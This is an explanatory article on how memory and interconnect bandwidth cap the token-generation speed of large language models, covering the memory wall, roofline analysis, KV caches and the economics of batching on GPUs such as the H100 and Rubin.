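# Memory and interconnect bandwidth as limits on how fast AI can run on conventional hardware

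## How a conventional computer feeds its processor

An AI system on a conventional computer can run no faster than the machine can bring data to its processor. The processor does the arithmetic, but the numbers it works on are stored in memory chips, on disks, or in another machine. Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes a memory can deliver per second, and interconnect bandwidth is the same quantity for a link between chips. For large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, these two rates often matter more than the speed of the arithmetic, because the processor has to reread billions of stored numbers for each fragment of text the model writes. They also bear on the more speculative question of whether an AI could think ten, a thousand or a million times faster than a person.

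### From the EDVAC to the memory wall

Nearly every computer in use follows the von Neumann architecture, a design in which a processor fetches both instructions and data from a separate memory. The mathematician John von Neumann (1945) described it in *First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC*, written for a machine that the University of Pennsylvania was planning under a US Army contract. The engineer J. Presper Eckert had written in January 1944 that the new machine would keep data and programs together in one addressable memory, and von Neumann joined the discussions that summer. The design is named after von Neumann alone, although others contributed ideas, because his colleague Herman Goldstine circulated the unfinished draft with only von Neumann's name on it.

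Storing the program in memory was attractive because operators could give the computer a new problem just by changing the memory's contents. On ENIAC, the Pennsylvania group's earlier machine, they had to move cables and reset switches.

A conventional computer has to move instructions and data between its memory and its processor. To add two numbers, the processor fetches an instruction, works out where the numbers are, fetches them, adds them and sends the result back. The addition is the shortest step. If the memory delivers numbers more slowly than the processor can add them, the processor is idle part of the time, and a faster processor would only be idle for longer.

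John Backus, who led the creation of the programming language Fortran at IBM, named the connection between processor and memory the "von Neumann bottleneck" in a Turing Award lecture published in 1978. In *Function-level computing*, Backus (1982) explained that everything in memory has to pass through this connection one word at a time, even when the machine must do the same thing to thousands of words. One of his examples is the inner product, in which a program multiplies two lists of numbers pair by pair and adds up the products, so that 1, 2, 3 and 4, 5, 6 give 4 + 10 + 18 = 32. A conventional program does this in a loop, and on each pass it fetches one number from each list, multiplies them and updates a running total. Backus was more concerned about the effect on programming languages than about the lost speed, but his example is relevant to AI because the work of a neural network consists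 mostly of inner products.

Processors of the following decade softened the problem with caches, small fast memories that hold copies of recently used data close to the arithmetic. Wulf and McKee (1995), in *Hitting the Memory Wall*, asked how long that would help. They started from the average time of a memory access:

average time = p × (cache time) + (1 − p) × (main memory time)

Wulf and McKee assumed that a cache access takes one processor cycle, that the cache can answer 99% of memory requests, and that main memory starts out four times slower than the cache. They then let processors improve by 80% a year and DRAM, the standard type of main memory chip, by 7%, so the gap widens by a factor of about 1.68 a year. After ten years, a DRAM access takes roughly 725 cycles instead of four, and the 1% of requests that need one raise the average access time to 8.25 cycles. About one instruction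 in five refers to memory, so once the average passes five cycles, memory alone limits speed and a faster processor doesn't help. Wulf and McKee called this point the memory wall and predicted that it was less than a decade away.

Wulf and McKee added that their prediction was "probably wrong too", like earlier forecasts of an end to faster computers. Its timing was wrong, if only because processor clock speeds levelled off in the mid-2000s. Anton Ertl, in TU Wien's *The Memory Wall Fallacy*, objected to their reasoning. They had assumed that a fixed share of requests miss the cache, but the number of unavoidable misses depends on how much memory a program touches and hardly at all on how many instructions it runs. A program that loads its data once and then works on it for an hour waits for that loading only once. The loading time is the memory used divided by the bandwidth, which Ertl put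 at a few seconds on the fast machines of the day.

Ertl was right about such programs, but a language model goes through billions of stored numbers, far too many to fit in a cache, for every word or so it writes. The processor therefore has to load them from memory again many times a second, whereas Ertl counted this loading only once per program.

The gap has kept growing in the chips that run AI. These are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which carry out many thousands of operations at once but still draw their data from separate memory chips. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) reports that the speed of NVIDIA's GPUs at 64-bit arithmetic rose 80-fold from 2012 to 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold. Those are annual increases of about 55% and 33%, much closer together than the 80% and 7% in Wulf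 and McKee's 1995 paper. However, Wulf and McKee were concerned with how long a single memory access takes, while the newer figures measure how many bytes arrive per second.

### Bandwidth, latency and capacity

Suppose a shop orders its stock from a warehouse two hours away. The warehouse's capacity is 100,000 boxes. A lorry leaves it every hour with 1,000 boxes, so the bandwidth is 1,000 boxes an hour. The latency, the delay before the first box of an order arrives, is two hours. Sending two lorries an hour doubles the bandwidth but doesn't change the latency.

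Now suppose each box contains a slip of paper naming the next box to order. The shop will receive one box every two hours, however many lorries the warehouse owns. Engineers measure memory latency in the same way, using a method called pointer chasing. Each value the processor reads is the address of the next one, so no two reads can overlap.

The time for an ordinary transfer is roughly the latency plus the size divided by the bandwidth, so latency matters less as the transfer gets larger. For example, a flash drive might deliver 4 GB (4 billion bytes) per second after a delay of some tens of microseconds. Transferring 4,096 bytes at that rate takes about one microsecond, so nearly all of the read time is the delay. A 140 GB read takes 35 seconds, which makes the delay negligible.

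### The levels of memory in an AI server

No existing memory is at once large, fast and close to the circuits that do the arithmetic. SRAM, the memory built into the processor chip, typically uses six transistors per bit, while DRAM uses one transistor and a tiny capacitor. DRAM can therefore hold far more data in the same area, but its cells are slow. According to SemiAnalysis, they operate in tens of nanoseconds (billionths of a second), while transistors switch in less than one. Designers therefore combine several levels of memory, with a little fast memory near the arithmetic circuits and progressively larger, slower memories further away.

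A GPU divides its arithmetic among many processor blocks. Each block has its own registers, which hold the numbers in immediate use, and its own first-level (L1) cache. Doubleword's *What happens when a GPU reads memory* follows a single read request. If the L1 cache holds the data, the data arrives in about 15.4 nanoseconds, or 40 clock cycles. If it does not, the hardware translates the program's address into a physical one and checks the second-level (L2) cache, which all the blocks share. If the data is not there either, the request leaves the processor for the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of DRAM chips placed beside the processor and joined to it by thousands of short wires.

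The table below describes an AI server of late 2026. From HBM outwards, it follows Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera central processors (CPUs). NVIDIA publishes the capacities and most of the data rates for this rack. The bandwidth of the host memory, which is the ordinary DRAM attached to the CPU, comes from Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*. The solid-state drive figures are Ma and Patterson's rough estimates for a flash card.

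The on-chip rows describe the previous generation, the Blackwell B200, which outside researchers have studied in some detail. Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran (2025), in *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture*, count 148 processor blocks. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture with Microbenchmarks* (2025) reports an L1 latency of 30 to 40 cycles for a related Blackwell chip, the same as in the generation before, and daily.dev's *The Evolution of NVIDIA Blackwell GPU Memory Architecture* gives the size of the B200's L2 cache. Manufacturers seldom publish on-chip bandwidths or full round-trip delays, so those entries are order-of-magnitude estimates. The hard disk row gives typical values for a large server drive.

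| Level | Capacity | Bandwidth | Latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registers | about 38 MB per GPU | hundreds of TB/s | about 1 ns |
| SRAM, L1 cache | about 38 MB per GPU | roughly 35 TB/s | 15–20 ns |
| SRAM, L2 cache | 126 MB per GPU | 10–20 TB/s | 100–300 ns |
| HBM | 288 GB per GPU | 19.2 TB/s | 10–100 ns in the memory, several hundred ns from the processor |
| Host memory | up to 1.5 TB per CPU | 1.2 TB/s | roughly 1 µs from the GPU |
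| Solid-state drive | 4 TB per drive | 4 GB/s | tens of µs |
| Hard disk | about 30 TB per drive | about 0.3 GB/s | about 10 ms |
| Network to other servers | the rest of the data centre | about 225 GB/s each way per GPU | a few µs |

*1 TB = 1,000 GB; 1 ms = 1,000 µs = 1,000,000 ns.*

Capacity grows about 2,000-fold from L2 cache to HBM, so large models are stored in HBM. Reading the whole 288 GB once takes 15 milliseconds. Bandwidth next drops steeply when the data is outside the GPU's own memory, and software can hide this drop from the programmer but not remove it. Graddon, Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Understanding NVIDIA Grace–Blackwell Unified Memory Through Placement-Controlled Microbenchmarks*, tested a Blackwell system in which the CPU and GPU share one set of memory addresses. The same simple calculation ran at 3,963 GB/s with its data in the GPU's HBM and at 304 GB/s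 with its data in host memory, a factor of 13. The higher figure is about half the 8 TB/s in the B200's specification, so the bandwidths in the table are best read as upper limits.

The hard disk's delay is mechanical. A disk turning 7,200 times a minute takes 8.3 milliseconds per turn, so the data takes 4.2 milliseconds on average to rotate to the head, and the arm has to move as well. The network is at the bottom of the table even though it carries data some fifty times faster than the solid-state drive, with a shorter delay. A server can often fetch data from another server's memory sooner than from its own drive.

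Fetching data from farther away also takes more energy. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, cite 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules for fetching 64 bits from DRAM outside the chip, compared with a few picojoules for an arithmetic operation on the chip. The figures come from an older manufacturing process, but Patel and Singh find that the ratio has not shrunk as fast as logic has improved.

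### How a language model writes a token

A language model reads and writes tokens, units of text that average about three quarters of an English word. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the vector by large tables of weights, numbers the model learned in training. Each multiplication is a long series of inner products, the operation in Backus's example.

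Llama 3 70B, a 2024 model from Meta whose design is public, has 70 billion weights in 80 layers. At two bytes per weight, they take up 140 GB. Many newer models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their weights for each token. Mixtral 8×7B, an example from Patel and Singh, has 46.7 billion weights and uses 12.9 billion of them per token. All 46.7 billion still have to be in memory because different tokens use different weights.

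Each layer has two parts. The feed-forward part works on one token by itself and holds most of the weights. The attention part lets a token draw on the text before it. For every token, attention computes a query, a key and a value, each of them a short vector. It takes the inner product of the newest token's query with the key of every token so far, converts the scores into shares that add up to one, and blends the values in those proportions. In the usual notation:

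Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where Q, K and V stand for the queries, keys and values, d is the length of a key, and softmax is the function that turns scores into shares.

A token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it, so they stay the same as the text grows. The machine therefore computes them once and keeps them in the KV cache, which usually sits in HBM next to the weights. (Despite the name, it has nothing to do with the L1 and L2 caches.) Without it, the model would have to process the entire text again for every new token. Patel and Singh give the size in bytes, for numbers of two bytes each:

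KV cache = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head length × tokens × 2

The first 2 stands for one key and one value. Heads are parallel copies of the attention calculation. Llama 3 70B has 8 key-value heads of length 128, and its cache takes about a third of a megabyte per token, or 1.3 GB for a text of about 4,000 tokens and 42.9 GB for one of 128,000. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, stored separate keys and values for each of its 96 heads. At 128,000 tokens, far more than it could read, its cache would have taken 618 GB, compared with 350 GB for its weights.

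The model runs in two phases. The first, prefill, processes the prompt. All of the prompt's tokens are available from the start, so the machine processes them together in each layer and uses every weight it fetches for hundreds or thousands of tokens. Arithmetic usually limits the speed of prefill. This phase produces the prompt's KV cache and the first token of the answer.

The second phase, decode, writes the rest of the answer one token at a time:

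1. The machine looks up the vector for the latest token.
2. For each layer in turn, it fetches that layer's weights from HBM, computes the token's query, key and value, adds the key and value to the KV cache, reads the cached keys and values of all earlier tokens, and runs the feed-forward part.
3. After the last layer, a final table of weights produces a score for every token in the model's vocabulary.
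4. The software picks one token on the basis of the scores, adds it to the text and returns to step 1.

When the machine serves a single user, it uses each weight it fetches in step 2 for one multiplication and one addition, then has to fetch that weight again for the next token. The arithmetic intensity, the number of operations per byte fetched, is therefore very low, and the arithmetic units are idle most of the time.

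A language model that generates text one token at a time cannot start on the next token until it has finished the current one, because each token it produces becomes input for the next. The layers within the model also run in order, so layer 41 must wait for the output of layer 40. Extra chips can share the work within a layer and finish it sooner, but they cannot start on a token before the previous one exists. Software can guess a few tokens ahead and have the model check them together, which saves time only when the guesses are right. Diffusion models avoid generating tokens in sequence by drafting them all at once and then refining the draft in repeated passes. Ma and Patterson identify diffusion models as the one recent trend that requires more arithmetic without putting extra strain on memory.

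A model that writes one token at a time must run many computations in strict order. A 1,000-token answer from Llama 3 70B takes 80,000 sequential layer computations, each with its own fetch from HBM. Reasoning models need even more, because they write a long series of intermediate thoughts before the first word the user sees.

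## When memory sets the speed instead of arithmetic

Any program must both do arithmetic and move data, and the slower of the two sets its speed. Which one is slower depends on the chip and on the program's arithmetic intensity, the number of operations it performs per byte fetched.

### The roofline model

Suppose a program does F operations and fetches Q bytes. On a chip that can do P operations per second, the arithmetic takes at least F / P seconds. If the memory's bandwidth is B, the fetching takes at least Q / B seconds. At best the chip does both at once, so the program takes at least as long as the longer of the two:

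time ≥ max(F / P, Q / B)

Dividing F by this time gives the highest speed the program can reach. F / Q is the arithmetic intensity, I, so:

attainable speed = min(P, B × I)

*Roofline* (Williams, Waterman and Patterson, 2009) named this formula after the shape of its graph. As intensity increases, the attainable speed rises in a straight line and then levels off, like a roof. The corner is called the ridge point, where I = P / B. Memory sets the speed of programs to the left of this point, and arithmetic sets the speed of programs to the right.

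AMD's Opteron X2, for example, could do 17.6 billion operations per second and fetch 15 GB per second from memory. A program with an intensity of 1, meaning one operation per byte fetched, can do at most 15 billion operations per second on it because memory is the limit. At an intensity of 2, the memory could support 30 billion, but the arithmetic units can do only 17.6 billion.

Williams and colleagues counted only the bytes moved between main memory and the caches, so a program that finds its data in a cache has a higher intensity. They called this quantity "operational intensity" to distinguish it from older measures, but most AI papers now call it "arithmetic intensity". They also used the bandwidth they could sustain in tests, which is lower than the rated figure. A pair of Opteron X4 processors sustained 16.6 GB/s out of a rated 21.2 GB/s.

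NVIDIA's H100, a 2022 GPU used for many of the published measurements, is rated at about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second and 3.35 TB/s of memory bandwidth. Its ridge point is therefore about 295 operations per byte. A program has to use each two-byte weight in about 590 operations before the H100's arithmetic becomes the limit.

### Why prefill and decode have different limits

A square table of weights with d rows and d columns takes up 2d² bytes at two bytes per weight. In decode with a single user, the chip fetches the whole table and multiplies it by one token's vector, which takes d² multiplications and about d² additions. The vector adds almost nothing to the bytes fetched. The intensity of this matrix-vector multiplication is therefore about 2d² / 2d², or one operation per byte. Because d cancels out, a bigger model has the same intensity.

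In prefill, the chip multiplies the same table by the vectors of all n prompt tokens together. This matrix-matrix multiplication takes n times as many operations but fetches the weights only once. The chip also reads n input vectors and writes n output vectors, which adds 4nd bytes:

I = 2nd² / (2d² + 4nd) = n / (1 + 2n/d)

Llama 3 70B computes its queries with an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix of weights. Processing one token with this matrix has an arithmetic intensity of 1 operation per byte moved, and processing 2,048 tokens together raises it to 1,365. A prompt of about 320 tokens is enough to reach the H100's ridge point, where the limit on speed shifts from memory bandwidth to arithmetic.

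Attention also has a low intensity in decode, because the chip must read the whole KV cache for each new token. *GQLA* (2026), a paper on a new form of attention, puts the intensity at about one operation per byte when every head has its own keys and values. In Llama 3 70B, eight query heads share each set of keys and values, which raises the figure to about eight, still far below 295.

Measurements on real chips show the same contrast. In *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper*, Siavashi, Maguire and colleagues (2026) read the hardware counters of an H100 NVL while it ran four open models with 8 to 32 billion weights. This version of the H100 has slightly faster memory and slightly slower arithmetic, which lowers its ridge point to 214. In prefill, the large multiplications kept the arithmetic circuits at 92% of their peak on average. In decode, with one to eight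 requests at a time, the arithmetic circuits averaged 7.9% of their peak, while the memory ran at about 64% of its peak.

Even 7.9% overstates the useful work, because the counter includes padding. The H100's matrix circuits process 64 rows at a time, but a single token fills only one, so the hardware pads the other 63 with zeros. For one multiplication in Llama 3 8B, Siavashi and colleagues calculated that the useful arithmetic was about 0.11% of the chip's peak, below the roofline limit of 1/214, or 0.47%, for an intensity of 1.

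Memory can also limit prefill when there are few new tokens to read. In a long chat, a server can keep the KV cache of the earlier messages and process only the latest one. When Siavashi and colleagues reused over 99% of the prompt, the arithmetic circuits dropped to 22.6% of their peak. That was an extreme case, with at most 16 new tokens per request, and most real chats would fall between the two results.

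### The speed limit for one stream of text

Since memory limits single-stream decode, its highest possible speed follows from the number of bytes the chip reads per token:

tokens per second ≤ bandwidth / (bytes of weights used + bytes of KV cache)

To generate one token with a model of 70 billion 16-bit weights, an H100 has to read 140 GB of weights from memory. This takes 42 milliseconds at its bandwidth of 3.35 TB/s, so it could generate at most about 24 tokens per second. The H100 could finish the arithmetic for one token, about 140 billion operations, in 0.14 milliseconds, so its arithmetic units would be busy about 0.3% of the time. For Llama 3 70B, a text of 128,000 tokens would add 42.9 GB of KV cache to read for each new token and lower the limit to 18 tokens per second.

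The example is only an illustration, because the model would not fit in an H100's 80 GB of memory. In practice, operators split such a model across several chips, which combines their bandwidth but introduces delays between them. The newer Rubin GPU can hold the whole model in its 288 GB of memory, and its bandwidth of 19.2 TB/s would limit it to 137 tokens per second.

These figures are for one stream. A server can process many requests together and use each fetched weight for all of them, which increases its total output without raising the limit for any single stream.

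### How close real chips come to the limit

Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, tested the formula on four NVIDIA GPUs. The study used three open models with 7 to 8 billion weights, all at 16 bits, and texts of 2,048 to 16,384 tokens. Of the 48 combinations, 44 gave results, and the other four ran out of memory on the smallest GPU. In each case Chen filled the KV cache, discarded five warm-up tokens and took the median time of the next 30. The shortest possible time is the size of the weights and KV cache divided by the rated bandwidth. The results for Qwen-2.5-7B with 2,048 tokens were:

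| GPU | Rated bandwidth | Shortest possible time per token | Measured time per token | Share of bandwidth used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L4 | 300 GB/s | 51.2 ms | 63.2 ms | 81% |
| L40S | 864 GB/s | 17.8 ms | 24.6 ms | 72% |
| A100 | 2,039 GB/s | 7.5 ms | 24.2 ms | 31% |
| H100 | 3,350 GB/s | 4.6 ms | 17.0 ms | 27% |

The H100 has 11 times the memory bandwidth of the L4 but generated tokens only 3.7 times as fast. The A100 was barely faster than the L40S, despite having more than twice the memory bandwidth.

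The measured time exceeds the shortest possible time by 7 to 17 milliseconds on every GPU, and this excess doesn't shrink as the memory gets faster. A better formula would therefore be:

time per token = bytes / bandwidth + fixed delays

An extra 12 milliseconds adds about a quarter to the L4's 51 milliseconds, but it nearly quadruples the H100's 4.6.

Chen suspected that much of the delay came from the CPU. A GPU runs a model as a series of small programs called kernels, about 280 per token for Qwen-2.5-7B, and the CPU has to launch each one. NVIDIA's CUDA Graphs feature records the series once and then replays it, which removes most of the CPU's work and leaves the kernels unchanged. Chen decided in advance to reject the explanation if the speedup was below about 15% on the H100 or above it on the L4. The H100 became 26% faster on average over ten sessions, and the L4 became 3% faster.

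The test shows that kernel launches matter more on a fast GPU, but they account for less than a third of the H100's delay. In those ten sessions, the H100 averaged 14.8 milliseconds per token without CUDA Graphs and 11.8 with them, while the shortest possible time was 4.6. Chen's conclusion that launch overhead is the main constraint on the H100 goes further than this result supports.

Better software removes much of the remaining delay. Chen ran the models in PyTorch, a general-purpose AI library, and measured 16.1 milliseconds per token for Llama 3.1 8B on the H100. Siavashi and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B, an earlier release of the same size and design, in vLLM, a program built for serving language models. They measured 5.27 milliseconds per token with the same length of text. Their H100 NVL has 16% more bandwidth, which explains only a little of the difference. By Chen's method of counting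 bytes, their run used about 79% of the card's bandwidth. The 27% in the table is therefore mostly a result of the software rather than the H100.

The L4's results also got worse with longer texts. Running Mistral 7B, it used 74% of its bandwidth at 2,048 tokens but only 35% at 16,384. The time per token rose by 90 milliseconds, but the extra KV cache accounts for only six of those. Chen notes that the arithmetic of attention is no longer negligible on a small GPU at such lengths, so the formula leaves out some of the work.

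### Delays that faster memory does not remove

Even vLLM leaves much of the bandwidth unused when the model is small. Spector, Juravsky and colleagues (2025), in *Look Ma, No Bubbles! Designing a Low-Latency Megakernel for Llama-1B*, studied a model whose weights take up only 2.48 GB. An H100 could in principle read the weights about 1,350 times a second, but vLLM and the similar program SGLang used at most half of its memory bandwidth.

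Part of the reason is that a kernel normally cannot start until the previous one has completely finished. If a kernel has 512 pieces of work and the GPU has 148 processor blocks, the first three rounds use every block, but the fourth uses only 68 and leaves 80 idle. Launching the next kernel then takes one or two microseconds, and its first data takes time to arrive. Spector and colleagues assumed a total pause of five microseconds per kernel, with seven kernels in each of the model's 16 layers. Those pauses alone would cut the speed from 1,350 to about 770 tokens per second.

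Merging the whole model into one kernel, a "megakernel", removed the pauses and used 78% of the H100's bandwidth. The AI company Cohere later built a complete serving program on the same idea, described in *Inside the megakernel serving engine for North Mini Code* (2026). North Mini Code is a mixture-of-experts model that reads about 7.1 GB per token, so an H100 could generate at most about 470 tokens per second. vLLM reached 185, or 39% of the limit, and Cohere's program reached 292, or 62%.

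A megakernel saves time partly by fetching weights early. The weights don't change while the model is running, so the GPU can load the next step's weights while it is still working on the current step. It can't do this with the results the next step needs from the current one, because they don't exist yet.

Passing intermediate results through memory became the largest delay when Spector and colleagues moved to the newer B200. Its memory could deliver the model's weights about 3,000 times a second, but their program took about 600 microseconds per token, which is roughly 1,700 tokens per second. The GPU spent 250 of those microseconds storing intermediate results, checking that they were ready and loading them again, at about half a microsecond per load or store. It spent another 200 on calculation and only 30 waiting for weights. The limit was now mostly latency, so doubling the memory bandwidth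 would have made little difference.

These pauses matter much less for large models. Five microseconds for each of seven kernels in 80 layers adds up to 2.8 milliseconds, while fetching 140 GB takes 42 milliseconds in the H100 example. The bandwidth limit is therefore a fairly good estimate for a large model on one chip with well-written software. It becomes too optimistic as the fetching time falls towards a millisecond, and an AI meant to think far faster than a person would need fetching times of a millisecond or less.

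### How fast arithmetic and bandwidth have grown

A chip's ridge point rises whenever its arithmetic speed grows faster than its bandwidth. Ma and Patterson report that the arithmetic speed of NVIDIA's GPUs grew 80-fold from 2012 to 2022 while their bandwidth grew 17-fold, so their ridge point rose nearly fivefold.

Those figures are for 64-bit arithmetic, which language models do not use. At 16 bits, NVIDIA's specifications imply a ridge point of about 139 operations per byte for the V100 of 2017, 201 for the first A100 of 2020, 295 for the H100 and 281 for the B200 of 2024. The ratio of arithmetic speed to memory bandwidth therefore roughly doubled in the five years from the V100 to the H100, but did not grow further with the B200.

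Micron, one of the three large makers of HBM, says the gap is still widening. Raghu Sreeramaneni, who works on HBM design there, gave a presentation in August 2026 at Hot Chips, an annual conference on processors. According to Tom's Hardware's *Micron warns HBM wafer penalty is widening with every generation*, Sreeramaneni said that computing performance grows about threefold every two years and HBM bandwidth less than twofold. Over a decade, those rates would multiply performance by about 243 and bandwidth by less than 32.

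Micron's performance figure is hard to compare with the others because the report doesn't give the number format. Chip makers have gained much of their recent speed by switching to 8-bit and 4-bit numbers. These formats also take up fewer bytes, so the same bandwidth delivers more numbers per second. A comparison that counts only the faster arithmetic overstates the gap between arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth.

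The bandwidth figure is easier to check. A 17-fold increase in ten years is about 1.8-fold every two years. The H100 gets 3.35 TB/s from five stacks of HBM, or 0.67 TB/s each, and Rubin gets 19.2 TB/s from eight, or 2.4 TB/s each. Bandwidth per stack therefore rose 3.6 times in four years, or 1.9 times every two years. The bandwidth of the whole GPU rose faster, by 5.7 times over the same period, because NVIDIA also added three stacks.

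### Whether the gap has to persist

Those three extra stacks were a design decision, so designers may have some control over the gap. Ma and Patterson expect it to keep growing. They also argue that current chips are badly matched to decode. They say companies have usually made inference chips by scaling down training chips, and that no GPU or TPU (Google's AI processor) had been designed solely for running language models when they wrote.

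There is good evidence that the balance is partly a choice. The four processors that Williams and colleagues compared in 2009 were on sale at about the same time, yet their ridge points ranged from 0.33 for Sun's UltraSPARC T2+ to 6.7 for Intel's Xeon. AMD raised the Opteron's ridge point from 1.0 to 4.4 in one generation. It more than quadrupled the arithmetic speed but kept the old socket to simplify the circuit boards, so the new chip had the same memory channels.

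The ridge point is much lower on one recent NVIDIA chip, the H20-3e. According to *GQLA*, this chip was made to comply with US export restrictions and has more bandwidth than the H800 but about one-seventh of its arithmetic speed. Its ridge point is therefore about 31, compared with about 295 for the H800 and H100. Software tuned for the H800 can reach the arithmetic limit on the H20-3e and leave some of its bandwidth unused.

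However, a lower ridge point does not by itself make a single stream faster. The speed limit for decode is memory bandwidth divided by the bytes read per token, so it doesn't depend on arithmetic speed. NVIDIA could remove six sevenths of the H100's arithmetic units and the limit in the 70-billion-weight example would still be 24 tokens per second. The H20-3e has a higher limit only because its memory is faster. Removing arithmetic units therefore raises the limit only if designers use the savings for faster memory.

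There may not be much silicon left to shift to memory. According to Sreeramaneni, memory already makes up about 90% of the silicon in a package with two GPUs. HBM is also expensive, and its connections have to fit along the edge of the processor.

Designers also have good reasons to keep the chip's arithmetic capacity. The same chips train models, read long prompts and serve many users at once, and in all of these jobs the chip can use each weight it fetches for many tokens. A company that sells mainly to customers with these workloads would lose business by building a chip to generate a single stream of tokens quickly.

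The ratio of arithmetic to bandwidth therefore depends heavily on what customers want, and it could fall if more of them paid for fast single streams. Bandwidth growth is harder to change. At 17-fold per decade, a tenfold increase takes about eight years.

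## The speed of one answer against the output of the whole machine

Serial speed is the number of tokens per second that a machine produces in one stream of output, and throughput is the number it produces for all its users together. Throughput can be a hundred or more times higher. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) estimates that a server with eight H100s could run Llama 3 70B for 127 users at once and give each 69 tokens per second. The server's throughput would be about 8,800 tokens per second, but the model would "think" through each answer at only 69, so a user would wait 14 seconds for a 1,000-token answer.

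### Sharing one reading of the weights

During decode, a server can use each weight it fetches for several requests by processing them together. It fetches a layer's weights once, applies them to the latest token of every request, and moves on to the next layer. After the last layer, every request has one new token. The requests don't have to start together, because the server can replace a finished request with a waiting one after any token.

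For a model with N weights of p bytes each, a batch of b requests and a chip with bandwidth B and arithmetic speed C, Erdil applies the roofline and gets:

time per token = max(pN / B, 2Nb / C)

The first term is the time to fetch the weights, which is the same for one request as for a hundred. The second is the time for the arithmetic, which grows with every request. The two are equal at the break-even batch size:

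b* = pC / (2B)

N cancels out, so b* doesn't depend on the size of the model. For an H100 at 16 bits, b* is 2 × 989 trillion / (2 × 3.35 trillion), or about 295 requests. It is the same at 8 bits, because each weight takes half as many bytes but the H100 does 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast. If the weights are stored in 4 bits and the arithmetic stays at 16 bits, b* falls to 74.

The table applies the formula to 70 billion 16-bit weights on one H100, again as if they fit in its memory. The costs use Erdil's rental price of $2 an hour.

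| Batch size | Time per token | Serial speed (tokens/s) | Throughput (tokens/s) | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 ms | 24 | 24 | $23 |
| 10 | 42 ms | 24 | 239 | $2.32 |
| 100 | 42 ms | 24 | 2,390 | $0.23 |
| 295 | 42 ms | 24 | 7,060 | $0.08 |
| 590 | 84 ms | 12 | 7,060 | $0.08 |

One copy of the model can handle up to 295 requests at once without slowing any of the answers. Beyond that, every answer slows down and the cost per token stops falling, so Erdil recommends sending the extra requests to a second copy of the model.

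Each user gets at most 24 tokens per second, whatever the batch size. Adding other users' requests to the batch puts idle arithmetic units to work but doesn't make anyone's next token arrive sooner.

### Why experts make batching less free

In a mixture-of-experts model, even a small batch slows everyone down. A single token needs only a few experts, but different requests need different ones, so the chip has to fetch more weights as the batch grows. If s is the total number of experts divided by the number each token uses, and the choices are random, Erdil expects a batch to need this share of them:

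share of experts fetched = 1 − (1 − 1/s)^b

Mixtral 8×7B uses two of its eight experts in each layer, so s is 4. One request needs 12.9 billion weights per token. Eight requests together need 90% of the experts, or about 42 billion weights in all. Fetching these takes 3.3 times as long, so throughput rises only 2.4-fold for eight times as many requests.

The break-even batch is also much larger, because a big batch has to fetch nearly all the weights, while the arithmetic for each request uses only the active ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, has 1.6 trillion weights and uses 49 billion per token, according to *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed*. This ratio of about 33 raises the H100's break-even point from 295 to roughly 9,600 requests.

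### Each request brings its own KV cache

Users can share the weights, but each conversation has its own keys and values. Llama 3 405B, the largest model in Meta's Llama 3 family, has 126 layers and 8 key-value heads of length 128. At 8 bits, or one byte per number, a conversation of 64,000 tokens has a KV cache of:

2 × 126 × 8 × 128 × 64,000 × 1 byte = 16.5 GB

The weights take up 405 GB at the same precision. Eight H100s have 640 GB of memory, which leaves room for the caches of 14 such conversations. The server would run out of memory long before it reached 295 requests.

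A larger machine has room for more. The 72 GPUs of a Vera Rubin NVL72 rack have 20.7 TB of HBM between them, enough for over 1,200 of these conversations. They still have to read every cache in full for every new token, however, so the time per token becomes:

time per token = (weights + b × cache) / bandwidth

| Batch size | Weights read | KV caches read | Data read per token produced | Time per token, relative to a batch of 1 |
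|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 405 GB | 17 GB | 422 GB | 1.0 |
| 8 | 405 GB | 132 GB | 67 GB | 1.3 |
| 25 | 405 GB | 413 GB | 33 GB | 1.9 |
| 100 | 405 GB | 1,652 GB | 21 GB | 4.9 |
| 295 | 405 GB | 4,872 GB | 18 GB | 12.5 |

At 25 requests, the caches already account for more than half of the traffic. Increasing the batch from 25 to 295 requests raises throughput by 83% but makes every answer take about 6.5 times as long. However large the batch, each token still requires reading at least 16.5 GB.

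The chip also no longer reaches its arithmetic limit at 295 requests, because each new request adds arithmetic and cache traffic in the same proportion. Erdil puts the intensity of attention at 2g / p operations per byte, where g is the number of query heads that share each set of keys and values and p is the number of bytes per stored number. Llama 3 405B has a g of 16, which gives 32 operations per byte at 8 bits, but the H100 would need about 590 to reach its arithmetic limit. Erdil concludes that models with ordinary attention are limited by bandwidth on long texts unless g is around 100 or the model compresses its cache.

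This sets a minimum cost for long conversations. Erdil's example is Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion weights, whose cache takes up 36 GB at 100,000 tokens. At $2 an hour for an H100, reading that cache costs $6.06 per million output tokens, and having more customers doesn't lower that cost. A provider can save a little by batching long conversations with short ones, which use some of the idle arithmetic capacity.

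Some price lists reflect the extra traffic. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* lists GPT-6.2 Astra at $80 per million output tokens with a short context and $120 with a long one. Anthropic's *Fast mode* instead lists a flat price for any context up to a million tokens, so customers with short conversations probably pay part of the cost of long ones.

### The advantage of having many customers

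A provider needs many simultaneous requests to fill its batches. A forum post, *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference*, estimates that someone running a large model alone might pay a thousand times as much per token as a large provider does. It also calculates that if 1,000 customers have to be active at any moment and each uses the service for ten minutes a day, the provider needs 144,000 customers, or perhaps a million if the service is to run well at quiet hours too.

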